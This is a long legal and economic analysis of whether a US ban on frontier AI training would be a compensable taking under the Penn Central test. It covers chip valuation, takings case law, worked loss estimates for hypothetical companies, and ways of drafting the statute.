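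The margins might not last either. Customers pay a premium for the best model. In June Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the closed ones by about four months. If American developers had to stop while foreign ones continued, free models could catch up within a year and force prices down. That would hurt the owner of a closed model much more than the owner of chips, who can rent them to people running the free ones. But under an international agreement like MIRI's, a company that already owned a leading model would face no new rival of similar size.

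An industry can also be enormous and still have too many data centers. Their owners planned for demand to keep multiplying, but an appraiser has to value what they built by the demand that remains. Aguirre's prediction is good evidence that lawful uses would survive, especially under his high caps, but it doesn't establish the price of a chip.

### What monitoring would cost the owner

The estimates so far assume that owners can offer their chips to anyone. MIRI's draft would require inspectors in any facility with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which might keep away some customers with confidential data, particularly if the inspectors came from a rival country. Compliance would also cost money. At 10 cents per chip-hour, it would take about 6% of what the owner clears in the middle case and 12% in the high case.

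The limit would also make resale harder. A buyer with only 16 H100s could still do useful work, since the chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory and, according to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. But an owner who wanted to sell 40,000 H100s outside monitored facilities would need at least 2,500 separate buyers. Most of the chips would go to the operators of approved facilities, who could bargain for a lower price because they would know the seller had few alternatives.

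How much the chips could earn depends heavily on whether governments come to trust the monitoring. If they don't, Barnett writes, they might as a last resort power off or disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would end the economic benefits of inference. The owner would then collect no rent, and the chips would be worth only their scrap value plus whatever a buyer would pay for the chance of their coming back on.

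Governments could also control inference more tightly. Barnett expects them to permit it on existing models because those models are not catastrophically dangerous. His definition of catastrophically dangerous includes models that could substantially help to develop dangerous successors. In its amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reports. If regulators decided that the leading models met Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous, they might allow chips to run only approved, weaker models. The glut would then be much worse than in the high case, because the ban would idle chips that had been serving customers as well as those used for research.

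## Measuring the loss under the Penn Central test

An owner whose chips keep half their value after a ban can't claim a total taking, but can still sue under the *Penn Central* test. The test's first factor is the ban's economic impact, which courts usually express as a percentage. Owners often prefer to measure the fall in their profits, while the government prefers to measure the fall in the property's market value. The results can differ enormously, as in one Federal Circuit case where the same restriction caused a loss of 219% by the first measure and 10.6% by the second.

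### Eggs, by price and by profit

In February 1990 the Department of Agriculture restricted egg sales from farms it had linked to outbreaks of salmonella poisoning. Investigators traced outbreaks to three farms in Indiana that belonged to a family business, Rose Acre. For 25 months the company could not sell the affected flocks' eggs in the shell. It sold them at about six cents less per dozen to plants that pasteurize eggs for products such as cake mix. Those plants took 42.6% of the 135 million dozen eggs the three farms produced during the restrictions.

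In *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States*, the trial judge looked at profit, found that it had fallen by 219.2%, and awarded the company about $5.4 million plus interest and costs. The Federal Circuit reversed him in 2009. Chief Judge Paul Michel gave most weight to the value of the eggs, which had fallen by about 10%.

Both figures can be right, because a small fall in price can wipe out a thin profit. If costs and quantities stay the same:

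fall in profit = fall in price / original profit margin

Rose Acre's margin had been at most 4.8%. Dividing 10.6% by 4.8% gives about 221%, close to the trial judge's figure. Michel used the example of a widget that costs $3 to make. If its price falls from $5 to $3, the maker loses all its profit and 40% of the widget's value, but if the price falls from $3.02 to $3, the maker loses all its profit and less than 1% of the value.

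Michel also objected to the profit measure because most takings decisions report lost value, so the trial judge had nothing to compare 219% with. A percentage fall in profit also has no upper limit and is meaningless for an owner who was only breaking even. The choice of measure depended partly on the unit of property. The court chose the eggs, but the question had confused everyone. The company's expert treated the whole business as the property while its lawyer argued for the eggs, and the government's expert used the eggs while its lawyer argued for the whole business.

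Profit would be an even worse guide for many AI developers. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a percentage fall in its profit would be meaningless. A ban might improve such a company's results for a while by ending the research that uses most of its computing budget. But a cloud company with a thin margin would favor the profit measure. If it keeps $10 of every $100 in rent and the rent falls by 20% while its costs stay the same, its profit falls by 200%.

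The court left room for the profit measure in other cases, noting that some assets are better valued by the future revenue they bring in. That description fits a rented chip much better than an egg. Rose Acre Farms (2010) asked the Supreme Court to decide which measure applies to a going business and how to choose the denominator, but the justices declined to hear the case.

### Apartments, by the year and by the lifetime

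The apartment owners in the *Cienega Gardens* litigation had property that earned income for decades. Their mortgages ran for 40 years, with a right to repay them after 20. Congress feared a shortage of cheap housing, so it passed laws in 1988 and 1990 that blocked early repayment. It restored the right in 1996.

In 2003, the Federal Circuit found a taking from four of these owners, relying on their annual return on equity, which was about 96% lower than what they could have earned elsewhere. In a later trial over other buildings, a judge used the same approach and found losses of 90.5% to 97.7%. The law limited each owner to 6% a year on the original investment, and the judge compared that with 8.5% on all the equity the owner had built up since. For an owner who had put in $1 million and now had equity of $10 million, the judge would compare $60,000 a year with $850,000, a loss of 93%.

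The Federal Circuit's *Cienega Gardens v. US* (2007) rejected that method because it treated each year's income as a separate property. A court has to consider the value of the building over its whole life. The opinion approved two ways to do this:

1. Compare the property's market value with and without the restriction on the day the restriction begins.
2. Divide the income lost to the restriction by all the income the property would otherwise earn over its useful life, with both discounted to present value.

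The Federal Circuit also required the trial judge to count benefits the law gave the owners, such as a chance to sell at fair market value. It pointed to an award of $10.5 million for a property appraised at $7 million as a sign that something had gone wrong.

In the Federal Circuit's *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), CCA could not prepay its mortgage for five years and ten days, and lost more than $700,000. That was 81.25% of its return for those years but, under the 2007 method, only 18% of the value of the property as a whole, and CCA lost the case. Judge Kimberly Moore followed the method because it bound her, but she plainly disliked it. She wrote that under it even a 99% loss of income for eight of a mortgage's remaining 20 years would not count as severe. Before discounting, that loss is about 40% of the income for all 20 years. She also limited the method to cases under these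 housing laws.

William Wade, an economist who later testified for some of the owners, criticized this line of cases in *Federal Circuit's Economic Failings Undo the Penn Central Test*. He argued that the court had borrowed its whole-life rule from *Tahoe-Sierra*, a dispute over total takings, and was judging a temporary loss of income with methods suited to valuing land.

If courts applied the whole-life method to a temporary pause on AI training, it would hurt the owners of chips much less than the owners of buildings. Suppose a chip would have earned money for five years, with 30% less each year, and a pause leaves it idle for the first two. Ignoring discounting, the lost share is:

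(1 + 0.7) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.240) ≈ 61%

If lawful uses of the chip earn half its usual net income, the loss is about 31%. A building that would have earned a steady rent for 30 years loses about 7% if it stands empty for the same two years, and half that if it earns half its rent.

The Federal Circuit was more favorable to owners in *Anaheim Gardens, L.P. v. United States* (2020). The trial judge had dismissed Wade's report because it measured lost rental income rather than lost market value. The appeals court held that no single method fits every case, and that owners of income-producing property may try to prove a loss through the future income they gave up. It revived five owners' claims on that basis. It also allowed experts to use figures from after the restriction began, not only the forecasts available at the time. An AI company could therefore present its actual rents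 after a ban. The government could present them too, and they would help its case if demand for inference had grown enough to put the idle chips back to use.

### What the property would have been worth anyway

All these methods compare the property's value under the restriction with its but-for value, which is what it would be worth without the restriction. The owner has to prove both. A group of car dealers lost their case because they did not meet that requirement. During the 2009 rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, the two companies ended many of their dealers' franchises. The dealers sued the United States, claiming that it had made this a condition of its financial help.

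In *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit accepted that the dealers' franchises were property. But the dealers had not alleged that the franchises would have been worth anything without the government's involvement. If the carmakers would have collapsed without the government's rescue, the franchises would have become worthless anyway, so the closures caused the dealers no loss. The court let the case continue and allowed the dealers to amend their complaints.

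Some of the Chrysler dealers went to trial and lost, as the Federal Circuit's *Taylor & Sons, Inc. v. US* (2020) explains. They conceded that Chrysler would have gone into liquidation without federal money, but their experts still valued the franchises as if Chrysler dealerships would carry on, one of them assuming they would last more than five years. The trial judge found that a bankruptcy trustee would have cancelled every franchise agreement, which left the dealers with no reliable evidence of value. The decision is not binding precedent, but it shows how closely judges examine the assumptions behind a but-for valuation.

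A company whose price depends on hopes of superintelligence would struggle to prove its loss. Suppose investors value a start-up at $20 billion, of which $18 billion reflects a 10% chance of building a system worth $180 billion. A court can award only losses that the owner proves with reasonable certainty, which the Federal Circuit describes as "more than a guess". The start-up could argue that market value is what buyers will pay, and that buyers routinely pay for chances. But it would still need evidence that its method was likely to work, that it could have raised the money to finish, and that no larger rival would have built the system first. Even then, much of the $18 billion would be expected profit, which is not a separate item of property under *College Savings Bank*.

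Government lawyers might go further and argue that, without a ban, there is some chance of a disaster that would destroy the company's property along with everyone else's. The dealers' case gives that argument some formal support, because the rescue the dealers complained of had prevented a collapse. A judge would probably find the probabilities too speculative to use in a valuation.

Share prices can also understate an owner's loss, because investors may see a ban coming. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance of one. The company trades at $8 billion beforehand and falls to $2 billion when the ban passes, an apparent loss of 75%. The earlier price already reflected the risk:

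8 = 0.6 × but-for value + 0.4 × 2

The but-for value is therefore $12 billion, and the true loss is 83%. An owner's expert would make this adjustment, and the government would dispute the 40%.

### Percentage losses in decided cases

Courts have never set a percentage loss at which an owner wins, but past cases give a rough idea. The table covers cases that courts decided without the total-taking rule, and the Federal Circuit collected several of the figures in *Rose Acre*. *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) concerned a brickyard that Los Angeles closed, and *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Company* (1926) concerned land that a zoning ordinance closed to industry. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal quarantine stopped farmers from using healthy turkeys for breeding.

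| Case | Property | Loss in value, unless stated | Did the owner win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) | Artifacts with eagle feathers | About 100% | No |
| *Cienega Gardens* (2003) | Subsidized apartments | 96% of annual return on equity | Yes |
| *Hadacheck* (1915) | Brickyard | 87.5% | No |
| *Yancey* (1990) | Breeding turkeys | 77% | Yes |
| *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) | Brewery | At least 75% | No |
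| *Euclid* (1926) | Land suited to industry | 75% | No |
| *CCA Associates* (2011) | Subsidized apartments | 18% (81.25% of return for five years) | No |
| *Maritrans* (2003) | Oil barges | 13.1% | No |
| *Rose Acre* (2009) | Eggs | 10.6% (219% of profit) | No |
| *Murr* (2017) | Two riverside lots | 9.4% | No |

An owner whose property has lost little of its value is very unlikely to win. In *CCA Associates* the Federal Circuit knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the property lost less than half its value. Even a large loss is not enough by itself, and the owners of the brewery and the brickyard lost their cases despite one. Those cases are much older than the *Penn Central* test, but in *Penn Central* the Supreme Court relied on *Hadacheck* and *Euclid* to show that a heavy fall in value does not establish a taking. The two winning owners in the table both lost more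 than three-quarters of their property's value, and one of them won on a measure that the Federal Circuit later rejected.

Overall, owners win about one case in ten. *No Murr Tests* (Harris 2018) cites a 2016 study by the law professors James Krier and Stewart Sterk as finding that fewer than 10% of *Penn Central* claims succeed in the lower courts. Frisch cites a 2003 study as finding that owners lose about 90% of takings claims. The older count of four wins in 41 federal appeals also comes to about 10%. These studies mix large losses with small ones, and most takings disputes concern land, so they are only a starting point for a claim over chips. The odds should be better than one in ten for a company that could prove an 80% loss, and much worse for one with a 20% loss.

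### Three companies under two bans

The following example uses invented values and two simplified, permanent bans. The narrow ban forbids training above a FLOP limit but does not restrict finished models, as MIRI's draft would. The broad ban also bars companies from possessing most general-purpose models, as the Sanders-Casar bill might if courts read it broadly, and leaves only narrow tools lawful.

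The first company is an AI developer that owns its chips and buildings, sells access to finished models, and is partway through training a new one.

| Asset | Without a ban | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips and network | $10 billion | $6.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Chips that serve customers | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Buildings | $8 billion | $7 billion | $4 billion |
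| Deployed models | $30 billion | $33 billion | $3 billion |
| Unreleased model | $12 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Total | $70 billion | $56.5 billion | $11.5 billion |

Under the narrow ban, chip prices fall because idle chips flood the rental market. The deployed models gain $3 billion in value, since no rival can release anything better. The developer can't finish the new model but can use the saved copy to help train small tools. Under the broad ban, most inference stops too, so chip prices collapse, and the developer has to delete everything except a few narrow models.

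The second company is a cloud provider whose customers all train frontier models and may leave if the law changes. It owns $8 billion of chips and network equipment and $4 billion of buildings, and it has $1 billion in cash. The value of the equipment falls to $5.2 billion under the narrow ban and $1.6 billion under the broad one. The value of the buildings falls to $3.2 billion under the narrow ban and $2 billion under the broad one.

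The third company is the $20 billion start-up, whose only aim is superintelligence. It rents all its computing. It has $1 billion in cash and owns secret methods and unfinished weights worth another $1 billion. The methods and weights would be worth $300 million under the narrow ban and nothing under the broad one.

Each company could propose several denominators. For the developer's training equipment under the narrow ban, for example:

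(10 − 6.5) / 10 = 35%

| Company | Denominator | Loss, narrow ban | Loss, broad ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased model | 83% | 100% |
| Developer | Training chips and network | 35% | 80% |
| Developer | All chips, network and buildings | 23% | 70% |
| Developer | All five assets | 19% | 84% |
| Landlord | Leases to training tenants | 100% | 100% |
| Landlord | Chips and network | 35% | 80% |
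| Landlord | Chips, network and buildings | 30% | 70% |
| Landlord | Everything, including cash | 28% | 65% |
| Start-up | Expected profits from superintelligence | 100% | 100% |
| Start-up | Secret methods and weights | 70% | 100% |
| Start-up | Methods, weights and cash | 35% | 50% |
| Start-up | The company, as investors priced it | 94% | 95% |

The developer would probably lose a challenge to the narrow ban. A court would most likely treat the training chips and network as the unit of property, by analogy with the barges in *Maritrans*, and a 35% loss is well below the loss in any successful claim. Only the unreleased model has lost more than half its value. To rely on that loss, the developer would have to persuade the court that the model was a separate item of property and that its value did not depend merely on a hope of finishing it.

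If the court considered all five assets, the two sides would argue over the $3 billion gain on the deployed models. Counting it would reduce the loss from 24% to 19%. Under *CCA Associates*, the government has to prove such a benefit with evidence that isn't speculative. Judge Timothy Dyk disagreed in that case and would have left the whole burden of proof with the owner.

Under the broad ban, the developer would ask the court to consider the whole business and government counsel would argue for the hardware alone, the reverse of their usual positions. The deployed models lose 90% of their value, more than the hardware does, so adding them to the denominator raises the overall loss from 70% to 84%. If the unit is the training equipment, the loss is 80%, slightly more than the turkey farmers suffered in the case they won.

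For the landlord, a larger denominator makes little difference, because almost everything it owns was used for the forbidden work. The leases look like a total loss, but a court would probably treat them as frustrated contracts, as in *Omnia*. That leaves a loss of 30% or 35% under the narrow ban, which is probably too small to support a takings claim, even if it bankrupts the landlord. If the landlord had borrowed $9 billion against its $12 billion of chips and buildings, a 30% loss would leave those assets worth $8.4 billion, less than the debt. Its shareholders' stake in the property would be gone, but a court following the 2007 *Cienega* decision would measure the loss against the property, not that stake.

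The start-up has lost the largest share of its price but has the least to claim for, since about $18 billion of the fall is profit it hoped to make. Its most plausible claim is for the loss on its secrets, which is $700 million under the narrow ban and $1 billion under the broad one. The government would want to add the start-up's cash to the denominator, but the ban doesn't affect the cash, and the court in *Maritrans* left out the company's unaffected vessels. If the broad ban makes the start-up delete its weights and stop using its methods, it could first claim a total taking of its trade secrets and use the *Penn Central* test only as a fallback.

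### Expectations and the character of the ban

The second factor is whether the owner invested because of the use that the ban removes, and whether it was reasonable to expect that use to stay lawful. In 2007 the Federal Circuit thought the most reliable evidence was what owners had told investors at the time. One housing prospectus assumed that the partnership would sell its building after 21 years for $1, which suggested that the investors wanted tax benefits and not the right to leave the program. The start-up could easily show that it relied on the forbidden work. The developer would have more trouble, because it might have bought many of the same chips just to serve customers. On reasonableness, Rose Acre won this factor even though its industry was heavily regulated, because the egg rules rested on new science and a new kind of testing. Companies that bought chips before anyone had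 proposed a serious training limit could make a similar argument, although their own public warnings about AI would count against them. Claims over chips bought after a ban would have almost no chance. In *Anaheim Gardens* one owner had bought its building after Congress blocked early repayment, and the Federal Circuit rejected its claim on that ground alone. A company with an 80% loss could therefore lose its case on this factor, but winning the factor would probably not be enough for a company with a 20% loss, since Rose Acre won it and still lost the case.

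The third factor is the character of the government action. Since the Supreme Court decided *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A. Inc.* (2005), judges no longer ask whether a ban would work, but look at how heavy the burden is and who bears it. The egg rules covered almost every producer in the country and protected public health, so this factor did not help Rose Acre. A training limit that applies to everyone and aims to prevent a catastrophe looks similar, though developers would point out that only a handful of companies train models large enough to exceed it. In the housing cases the factor favored the owners, because Congress had cancelled rights in their contracts and made a few of them pay for a public benefit. A ban that cancelled existing leases, or set its limit to catch one company, would invite the same criticism. *Yancey* is the developer's best answer to the safety argument, because the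 quarantine there also served animal health and the farmers' birds were not sick. A developer that had to delete a model with a clean safety record could compare itself to those farmers. With that comparison and an 80% loss, it might win one time in three. With the 35% loss under the narrow ban, its chance seems lower than one in twenty.

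## Writing the ban so that the lawful uses are real

The developer in the last example is much more likely to win against the broad ban than against the narrow one, mostly because the broad ban leaves far fewer uses lawful. Congress decides how many uses stay lawful when it writes the statute. But almost every clause that protects a lawful use also allows more computing to continue, which reduces safety somewhat.

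### Naming the uses and keeping deployed models running

The easiest step is to list the lawful uses in the statute, such as running models outside the ban, training below the limit and scientific computing. Government lawyers could then point to uses that no official may refuse, and banks could lend against them. Scher and colleagues want explicit exemptions for AI built for one application, such as self-driving cars. The statute should also protect companies that reasonably relied on the list, since few managers would risk prison over a disputed definition. A list would weaken safety because developers would try to fit general models into its categories, and Congress is slow to correct a list. Letting an agency suspend a listed use would reduce this danger but make the use less certain.

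Letting companies keep running their deployed models probably helps the government's case most. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City*, Justice Brennan stressed that the owners could keep using the terminal as they had for 65 years, and he considered that use their "primary expectation" for the site. A company that can still sell last year's model is in a similar position.

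The statute also has to cover updates. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP per run, a tenth of their limit for new models. For a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, each update could use at most 0.25% of the original compute. That might be enough to correct errors or adapt the model to a customer's documents, but probably not to add major new abilities.

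A clause protecting every model on sale is riskier the more capable those models are. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. The risk therefore grows the later Congress passes the clause, because the models on sale will be more capable by then.

### A deadline for conversion permits

If an owner needs permission to convert a training cluster, delay can remove much of the cluster's remaining value. In the middle case of the rental model, a chip nets about $1.56 an hour, so 40,000 chips earn about $46 million a month. The ban cuts the example cluster's value from $1.6 billion to $940 million. If the $940 million figure assumes immediate conversion, a six-month wait would remove another $273 million and raise the loss from 41% to about 58%.

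In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court suggested that a halt of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". A deadline of 60 or 90 days would easily avoid that skepticism, especially if owners could run approved models under inspection while they waited.

Automatic approval after the deadline would be risky, because inspectors might not have secured the cluster by then. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled industry might take a decade or more. It would be safer for the government to compensate the owner for lost rent when a decision is late.

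### Waivers and the final-decision rule

A hardship waiver lets an official excuse an owner from part of the ban. It can settle the worst cases before they reach court. It also affects when owners can sue, because an owner must first get a final decision on how the rule applies to its property. Without that decision, judges can't determine whether the regulation goes too far.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) shows the limits of that requirement. Palazzolo asked in 1983 to fill all his marsh, and in 1985 to fill 11 of its 18 acres for a beach club. The state refused both requests, and its highest court thought he should have tried a smaller project. Justice Kennedy disagreed because another application would have been futile. Owners must take reasonable steps to let officials use their discretion, including asking for any waiver the law allows, but Rhode Island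 granted exceptions only for a "compelling public purpose", which no ordinary use of the marsh could meet. By the same reasoning, a company could sue over an AI ban without first applying for a waiver that no company could obtain.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021), a couple had promised their tenant a lifetime lease in return for permission to convert their building to condominiums. They later asked the city to excuse them from the lease, and it refused. The Ninth Circuit thought the refusal wasn't final because the couple had asked too late. The justices held that "nothing more than *de facto* finality is necessary", so a procedural mistake doesn't make a claim premature once the government has committed itself. But a claim can be premature if officials could still change their decision.

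An AI company that ignored an open waiver process would therefore probably have to apply before suing. If it applied late and the agency firmly refused, it could sue. Congress could be stricter, since the Court noted in *Pakdel* that Congress may require people to complete an agency's procedures before suing. Part of the reasoning in *Pakdel* also rests on a civil-rights statute that covers state and local officials, not the United States. Even so, judges might resist a rule that ended a constitutional claim because of a late application.

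Officials can't use the process to avoid deciding, either. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes at Monterey, Ltd.* (1999), landowners wanted to build on 37.6 acres of the California coast. Zoning allowed more than 1,000 housing units, and in 1981 they proposed 344. The planning commission refused and suggested 264, then rejected 264 and suggested 224, then rejected 224 as well. The city council asked for a plan with 190 units and eventually approved one, subject to conditions. The owners spent most of a year meeting the conditions, and the commission's staff recommended approval, but the city refused again.

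A jury found for the owners, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The case is weaker authority now because the jury could have relied on a finding that the refusal did not reasonably serve a public purpose, and the Court abandoned that ground in *Lingle*. It is still a good example of what an agency should avoid.

The waiver clause also poses the greatest safety risk. A developer whose frontier model is 95% trained has a strong hardship case, but finishing that model may be what the ban is meant to prevent. Officials could more safely extend conversion deadlines, reduce fees or relax the limits for narrow systems, and leave the developer of the unfinished model to seek compensation instead of a waiver.

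### Paying for assets with no use left

Musser advises AI regulators to give companies a way to claim compensation without going straight to federal court. He thinks this makes courts less likely to strike down a whole statute or to second-guess the amount paid. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that sent pesticide companies to arbitration first. In *Philip Morris*, the First Circuit struck down a state law that had no compensation mechanism.

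A federal ban already has some of that protection, because companies can sue under the Tucker Act unless Congress withdraws the right. The statute should say that it preserves this right. Arbitration would then mainly add speed and a more predictable price for the few assets with no lawful use, such as weights a developer must delete or network equipment that suits only very large training runs. A general buyback of chips would probably go further than the Constitution requires.

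Paying developers may also improve safety. Barnett describes verifiable deletion of model weights as an unsolved problem, and a developer who has been paid has less reason to hide a copy. But a promise to pay for forbidden models would encourage developers to train them before the ban took effect. Congress could limit payment to models that existed when the bill was introduced. Developers of later models could still sue, but they would have trouble showing that they reasonably expected to keep those models.

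### A tradable right to train

Transferable development rights let an owner who can't build on one site sell the unused building rights for use on another. The owners in *Penn Central* had such rights. Brennan thought these rights might not have been full compensation if there had been a taking, but they "mitigate" the burden and so counted in deciding whether a taking had occurred.

The question returned in *Suitum v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1997). Bernadine Suitum could not build on her lot near Lake Tahoe because it carried runoff into the watershed, but she received rights she could sell to owners of buildable land. The agency's appraiser valued the bare lot at about $7,000 to $17,000. Adding the appraiser's figures for all the rights she had or could obtain brings the total to roughly $43,000 to $61,000. Suitum called the program a "sham", and a former agency employee thought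 the rights had little or no market.

Justice Souter held that Suitum could sue without first trying to sell her development rights, since courts often estimate prices without a sale. He left open whether the rights counted in deciding if there was a taking or only in deciding what the government owed. Justice Scalia, joined by Justices O'Connor and Thomas, would have counted them only as compensation. He reasoned that the rights let other people build on their land but gave Suitum no use of her own. If the rights counted in deciding whether there was a taking, he warned, a government could avoid paying full compensation by handing out something worth much less. He distinguished *Penn Central* because the owners in that case held nearby parcels that could use the rights.

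The AI counterpart would be an allowance for lawful training. Suppose the owner of the example cluster receives 40 allowances a year for five years, each good for one run of up to 10^24 FLOP, and can sell them for $1 million each. Ignoring discounting, they are worth $200 million. If a court counts them as Brennan did, the loss falls from 41% to 29%:

(1,600 − 940 − 200) / 1,600 ≈ 29%

On Scalia's view the loss stays at 41%, and the $200 million only reduces what the government would owe if the owner won.

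The comparison fails because a forbidden training run is just as dangerous in someone else's building, whereas New York could protect the terminal and still allow a tower a block away. The allowances would therefore have to cover runs below the limit, and nobody would pay for one if such runs were freely available. Congress would first have to ration lawful training, removing from everyone a use the ban had left lawful so that it could give part of it back to some. It would also have to stop buyers from combining ten allowances into one run of 10^25 FLOP. An allowance might work as partial compensation for an owner who has already won a takings claim, but it's a poor way to avoid a taking.

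### When the limit has to fall

The plan is most likely to fail over time. As training methods improve, a fixed FLOP limit permits increasingly dangerous models. Barnett writes that the limit "must be lowered" once dangerous models can be trained below it. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of *r* each year, a limit that holds capability constant is:

limit after *t* years = original limit / *r*^*t*

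With *r* = 3, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 would fall to 10^22 in about 4.2 years. With *r* = 60, the top of the range Barnett cites, it would fall that far in about 13 months. The size of cluster that owners may run without monitoring would also have to shrink. With *r* = 3, the exemption for 16 H100s would cover less than one after three years.

The first of these changes may cost owners less than it seems. If methods improve threefold, a training run of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP next year would produce as good a model as a run of 10^24 FLOP this year, so the market for tools need not shrink. Chip owners would lose some demand for training, but training was already a minor use of chips under MIRI's draft. The loss would be serious if regulators had to restrict inference, because most of the value owners retain comes from it.

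Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to avoid having to lower the limit on computing. This may also reduce the compensation the government owes under the Takings Clause. The clause protects chips and buildings, which are affected each time the limit falls, but not the careers and expected profits that research restrictions mostly affect. Owners of secret training methods might still have a claim.

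Suppose regulators tighten the rules four times, and each step removes 30% of the value the $1.6 billion cluster would otherwise have had at that point. The table leaves out ordinary ageing, which the owner can't claim compensation for.

| Step | Value before the step | Value after | Loss from this step | Loss from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,600 million | $1,120 million | 30% | 30% |
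| 2 | $1,120 million | $784 million | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | $784 million | $549 million | 30% | 66% |
| 4 | $549 million | $384 million | 30% | 76% |

None of these steps alone comes close to supporting a successful *Penn Central* claim, but together they cost the owner almost as much as the 77% that the turkey farmers lost in *Yancey*. The government would argue that each rule is a separate regulation, so the loss should be measured from the property's value just before that rule. The owner would measure it from the value without any of the rules.

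Three cases give the owner some support. In *Palazzolo*, Kennedy refused to let a state "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause", so an old restriction doesn't become part of the baseline just because time has passed. In *Del Monte Dunes*, the jury could judge the last refusal in light of everything that came before it. In *Penn Central*, New York conceded that the owners could seek relief later if the terminal stopped being economically viable, so an owner who loses a challenge to an early step may still be able to bring another challenge later.

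None of these cases settles the baseline for a series of separate rules. A court would probably add the steps together if one statute required them and the same company owned the chips throughout. It would be more likely to separate them if Congress passed a new law each time in response to new evidence. A published schedule gives companies that buy chips after enactment warning of every later cut, but it also makes it easier for existing owners to present all the cuts as one regulation.

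If a fifth step ends the last lawful use, the owner can claim a total taking under either baseline, because the loss from that step alone is 100%. The baseline still affects compensation, since the government might owe $384 million under its own baseline and $1.6 billion under the owner's.

Owners generally have six years to sue the United States. In *United States v. Dickinson* (1947), where a government dam flooded land gradually, the Supreme Court let the owner wait to sue until the damage had stabilized. A company probably could not rely on that rule for a series of new regulations, so it might have to sue over an early one before knowing how many would follow.

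Congress could reduce the problem by guaranteeing that inference on named models stays lawful for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and paying owners if regulators end it sooner. The drawback is that regulators might hesitate to stop a dangerous model if they had to pay owners to do it.

### Signs that a lawful use exists only on paper

A judge or a congressional committee could check for these signs a year or two after a ban begins:

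- **Nobody obtains the permits.** The number of approvals matters more than the number of permits on offer. The owners in Monterey went through five formal refusals and 19 site plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Juries OKd in Land Development Cases*. An agency that adds a new demand after every refusal is probably not going to approve anything.
- **Another body can block the use.** Leagle's copy of the Monterey opinion mentions a sewer moratorium by a different agency that would have prevented or delayed building on any new plan. A converted data center might similarly have its AI permit but no permission to draw power.
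- **Monitoring costs more than the use earns.** Suppose resident inspectors cost $1 million a year at every site. In the middle case that is a trivial share of revenue for 40,000 chips, but a site with 32 chips takes in less than $500,000. Owners would need about 73 chips to break even. A fee per chip, or public funding for inspectors, would avoid this.
- **Lenders, insurers and customers stay away.** If the penalties are severe and the definitions vague, a use can be lawful and still attract no business.
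- **There are no buyers, or the government is the only one.** A sale doesn't settle the matter. The Monterey developer sold its land to the state for a small profit, the Los Angeles Times reports, and the jury still awarded it $1.45 million. As in *Lost Tree*, what counts is whether a buyer could put the property to use.
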